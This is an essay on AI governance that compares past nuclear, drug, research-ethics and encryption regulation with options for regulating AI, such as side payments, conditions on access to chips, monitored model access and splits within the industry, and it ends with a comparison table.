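People disagree more about the risk from AI than they did about the destructive power of an atomic bomb. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are personal judgements, often differing by a factor of ten or more, because there are no similar past events to count. That is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it doesn't mean governments must wait for better ones. In 1957, Congress had to decide who would pay for a reactor accident even though insurers had no record of such accidents. Even when people agree about a danger, they may not agree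 on a remedy. Röhrlich notes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

The hardest difference to deal with is that a serious AI disaster may come without a smaller one first. Thalidomide and Tuskegee did terrible harm, but Congress could study what had happened and change the law. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* quotes Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, asking whether the world could skip waiting for a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a warning small enough to learn from, and it exposed weaknesses in how companies isolate their AI agents. But it revealed little about other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

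### Six ways past rules overcame resistance

A focusing event helps most when somebody already has a proposal. Kefauver's drug bill was in Congress when the thalidomide disaster became known, and the AI chip measures were already in the defence bill when the allegations about Nvidia came out. Supporters of AI safety law now have state laws to copy and federal drafts to revise. But the event may come too late or concern a different danger from the one the proposal addresses. Even an enormous shock is not enough by itself, as the decade between Hiroshima and the creation of the IAEA shows.

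Concessions helped win support for the 1963 test ban, when the weapons laboratories were given more underground tests, and for the NPT, which promised help with civil nuclear power. In American AI law, the nearest equivalent is for Congress to preempt state laws in return for binding federal rules. The danger is that the concession outlasts the protection gained in return. If the federal rules prove weak, the public could end up with less protection than before.

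An international agreement could offer members access to AI. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS suggested to CyberScoop that countries that accept controls could get easier access to powerful models for peaceful research. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy doubted that countries would need the offer, because companies already have good reasons to spread AI's benefits. Countries can use a chatbot by subscribing, without the foreign help they needed to build a reactor. Chips might be a more valuable offer, since many governments want their own data centres and objected to the American quotas of January 2025.

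The Public Health Service gained its power over medical research by requiring universities that wanted grants to set up review committees. A government can put similar conditions on its AI contracts, but the biggest developers have many other customers and could give up a contract more easily than a university could give up its grants. Conditions on access to chips or rented computing power would reach more of these developers. In either case, the conditions would bind only developers that need what the government controls. Similarly, the research rules did not cover Facebook's experiment on its users because the company did not depend on federal grants.

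The drug companies' case for testing in prisons weakened once John Arnold and others had shown that trials with volunteers outside prison worked. For AI, one possible substitute is to offer a powerful model through a monitored service instead of as a download. Ordinary users would keep most of the benefits, but people who need to alter the model or keep their data private would not. Armed forces will be harder to satisfy. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security without having a military substitute. The 1963 test ban treaty fits this pattern, because it still allowed underground tests.

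The 1946 plan for an international uranium monopoly relied on controlling a scarce input, and Britain and the Netherlands did the same in the 1970s when they kept Urenco's centrifuges from Brazil. Advanced chips are the obvious equivalent in AI. Nvidia dominates their design, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and that company depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips.

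Sastry and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, see limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. Hardware controls cannot recall a model that someone has released, and they weaken each year as training becomes more efficient. But chips, unlike uranium, wear out and become obsolete, which helps the controls because a country that cannot buy new chips falls behind even if it keeps its old ones.

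Disagreement among those being regulated can also help a rule pass. Part of the West German nuclear industry came to support the NPT in 1969, which undercut the claim that the treaty would ruin the industry. Among AI companies, Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, while leaders of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have funded the opposing side. But a company that supports regulation when others oppose it will usually ask for a rule it can accept, as Anthropic did in California and in Congress. The German companies changed sides only after the treaty had guaranteed their right to civil technology, so winning over part of an industry may require a concession.

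### Controls that missed their target

Some controls failed because they restricted the wrong thing. The encryption limits did little to stop determined spies and criminals but left ordinary users with weak keys. They also damaged the trust the government had earned. Vermeer recounts that in 1979 the NSA began talking openly with universities about encryption research, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review. That agreement broke down over the next two decades as businesses used encryption more and officials did not consult companies enough before making decisions.

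An overly broad rule can sometimes be fixed by narrowing it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information over the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the first draft would have covered any such information, while the final law applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The 2013 spyware rule also improved once governments exempted researchers who report security flaws.

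Klyman and Piliero would mostly restrict conduct involving AI rather than the technology. In 2015, for example, the American and Chinese presidents promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither country could stop the other from learning how to hack. Rules on conduct burden harmless users less than rules on technology do, and they go out of date more slowly. However, they usually take effect only after someone has broken them, and they work poorly for software that does damage nobody ordered, so dangerous models still need some checks before release.

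A rule's aim also affects who opposes it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that some scholars opposed California's SB 1047 because they thought the state was restricting people's freedom on the basis of disputed assumptions. Olson's logic does not explain their opposition, since they had little money at stake. Concessions to companies would not win them over, but better evidence of the danger or a less restrictive rule might.

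### The six means compared

| Means | Past case | Nearest AI equivalent | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal ready before a focusing event | Kefauver's drug bill and thalidomide | State safety laws and federal drafts | The first serious disaster may be too large to learn from |
| Side payment | Underground tests in return for the 1963 ban | Preemption in return for federal rules | The payment may outlast the protection |
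| Conditions on money or access | Review committees at universities with federal grants | Terms in government contracts and for access to chips | Large developers do not depend on government money |
| Proof of a safer substitute | Drug trials with free volunteers | Monitored access instead of downloads | Armed forces may accept no substitute |
| Control of a scarce input | Urenco's centrifuges kept from Brazil | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Models can be copied and need fewer chips each year |
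| Split among the regulated | West German companies that came to support the NPT | Anthropic's support for some safety laws | The friendly company may shape the rule to suit itself |
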